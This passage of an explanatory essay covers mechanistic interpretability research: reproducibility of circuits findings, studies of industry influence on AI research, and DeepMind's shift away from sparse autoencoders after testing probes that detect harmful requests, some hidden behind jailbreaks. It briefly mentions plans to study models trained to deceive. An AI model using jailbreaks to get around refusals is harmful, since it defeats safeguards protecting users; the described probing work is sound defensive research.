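The two sides have since moved closer, partly for practical reasons. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that students want to work on mechanistic interpretability and that charities pay for it, so NLP researchers have reasons to adopt the label. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT, including Casper. It appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in September 2025.

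### Which models, and who could check the results

The group did not always study its employer's models. CLIP and the language models belonged to the companies where the group studied them. However, the group did most of its InceptionV1 research at OpenAI, which had no commercial interest in an old image classifier from Google, a rival.

What outsiders could check depended on what each company released.

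| Model | What outsiders could use | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | The weights, the Lucid library, notebooks and the pictures on Microscope | Nothing essential |
| CLIP | Smaller versions of the model | The largest versions, at first |
| Anthropic's language models of 2021 | A description of Garcon, and the PySvelte diagram library | The models' weights and Garcon's code |

The 2024 discovery of the missing curve detectors in InceptionV1 is good support for the original claim, although it concerns the same copy of the same network. No outside group appears to have repeated the most demanding test, rebuilding the circuit by hand. Fort quickly confirmed that written labels could override what was in a picture when CLIP classified it.

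Induction heads are the finding others have reproduced most often, even though Anthropic did not release its models. Anyone can test for them by running a public model on a repeated random sequence. After leaving Anthropic, Nanda wrote TransformerLens, a free library inspired by Garcon, and beginners now use it to find induction heads in GPT-2 as an exercise. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts credits the discovery with helping others design better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Potts co-wrote the work on causal abstraction, so he has a stake in defending the field, but he had no part in this finding.

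Curve detectors and induction heads have held up, so *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an opinion piece in AI Frontiers, goes too far in claiming that no interpretability finding has stood the test of time. But outsiders can repeat a result only if it also occurs in a model they can access, so they still cannot reproduce circuits that Anthropic reports only in its commercial models.

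### What studies of industry influence measure

Two studies have tried to measure how far companies shape AI research in general. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) used published CVs to see which computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had taken money from large technology companies. They compared these companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. Their list of companies includes OpenAI.

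| Professors | Direct funding from the companies | Share of those with known funding |
|---|---|---|
| All | 77 of 149 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 | 58% |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 | 58% |

The 77 are 29% of all 267 professors, many of whom published too little about their funding to classify. Among professors whose funding was known, the share with company ties rose to 84% when Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs and support during a doctorate. They argue that money can distort research because people who need funding will tend to ask questions the funder likes, but they don't claim that the companies intended this. They also warn that four elite universities can't represent all of academia and that the comparison with tobacco is imperfect.

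They studied professors, who can look for another funder and often keep their posts if a grant ends. Olah's group depended on one company for its whole income, so their concern applies more strongly to it, although their percentages don't cover it. There is no public evidence that any of the three employers suppressed or altered a circuits paper. OpenAI let its staff publish findings that CLIP linked terrorism with the Middle East and could be fooled with a piece of paper. If employers influenced which projects people proposed, that would leave much less evidence.

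In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, published in *Science*, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) looked at AI research as a whole. In 2004, 21% of new AI doctorates from North American universities went into industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. They argue that companies that dominate applied work can also steer basic research, because both often use the same AI models.

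Most of these measures would have missed Olah's group before 2021. Olah had no doctorate, Distill was not a conference, and InceptionV1 was small. The figure for the largest models fits the group better after it moved to Anthropic, where it could study systems that hardly any university could build. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson want universities to have enough people and computing power to audit companies' models or build alternatives, but they don't ask for academia to do a fixed share of the work. That capacity would help outsiders check circuits that they can't check now.

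### DeepMind changes direction

A team inside a company can also drop a line of research quickly. In 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which Google had formed by merging Google Brain with DeepMind, decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Nanda and Shah were both on the team, which had already trained and released a large set of these autoencoders for Gemma, Google's family of open models.

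Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the decision in an informal post of results that they didn't think suited a paper. Nobody knows the "true" features of a language model, so the team couldn't check a sparse autoencoder's results against them and chose a practical test instead. If autoencoders find the concepts a model really uses, they should help with a task that people already care about. The team picked the task of spotting users who ask for something harmful.

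The standard tool for this is a linear probe, trained here to give harmful requests a high score. The team compared it with probes that used only one or a few of the autoencoder's features. It expected these to work better on unfamiliar requests because they have fewer chances to fit coincidental patterns in the training examples.

The training set had 4,046 examples. Some hid a harmful request behind a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. Others included a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as its word count. The team then tested the probes on 3,850 examples from other sources, with tricks that were not in the training set.

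The ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on the new examples. A probe with one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training set. With about 20 features it could, but it did distinctly worse on the new examples. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity also did worse, which suggests that the reconstruction lost information needed for the task.

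Smith and colleagues noted that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the autoencoder could be working properly. Autoencoder features had also helped them notice that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, an accident that any probe might have exploited. They called their results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify changing direction, and gave more weight to several other groups' disappointing results. They concluded that the field had probably invested too much in autoencoders, but not that everyone should stop working on them. They planned to turn to comparing models with one another, studying models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before they answer.

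Some of the supporting evidence has gone through peer review. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders at jobs such as spotting poor data. Rajamanoharan and Nanda are among its five authors, so it isn't fully independent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports a test of four designs on artificial data with known features. Three of the designs accounted for around 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

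These are scientific reasons, and the results reflected badly on the team's own earlier work. Nothing in the post suggests that managers ordered the change, though a public post might not mention it if they had. An academic with a three-year grant to improve autoencoders would have found it harder to change direction. Researchers with the same freedom can also choose differently. Smith and colleagues had also doubted methods closely related to the sparse autoencoder, but Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used one that year to trace circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku.
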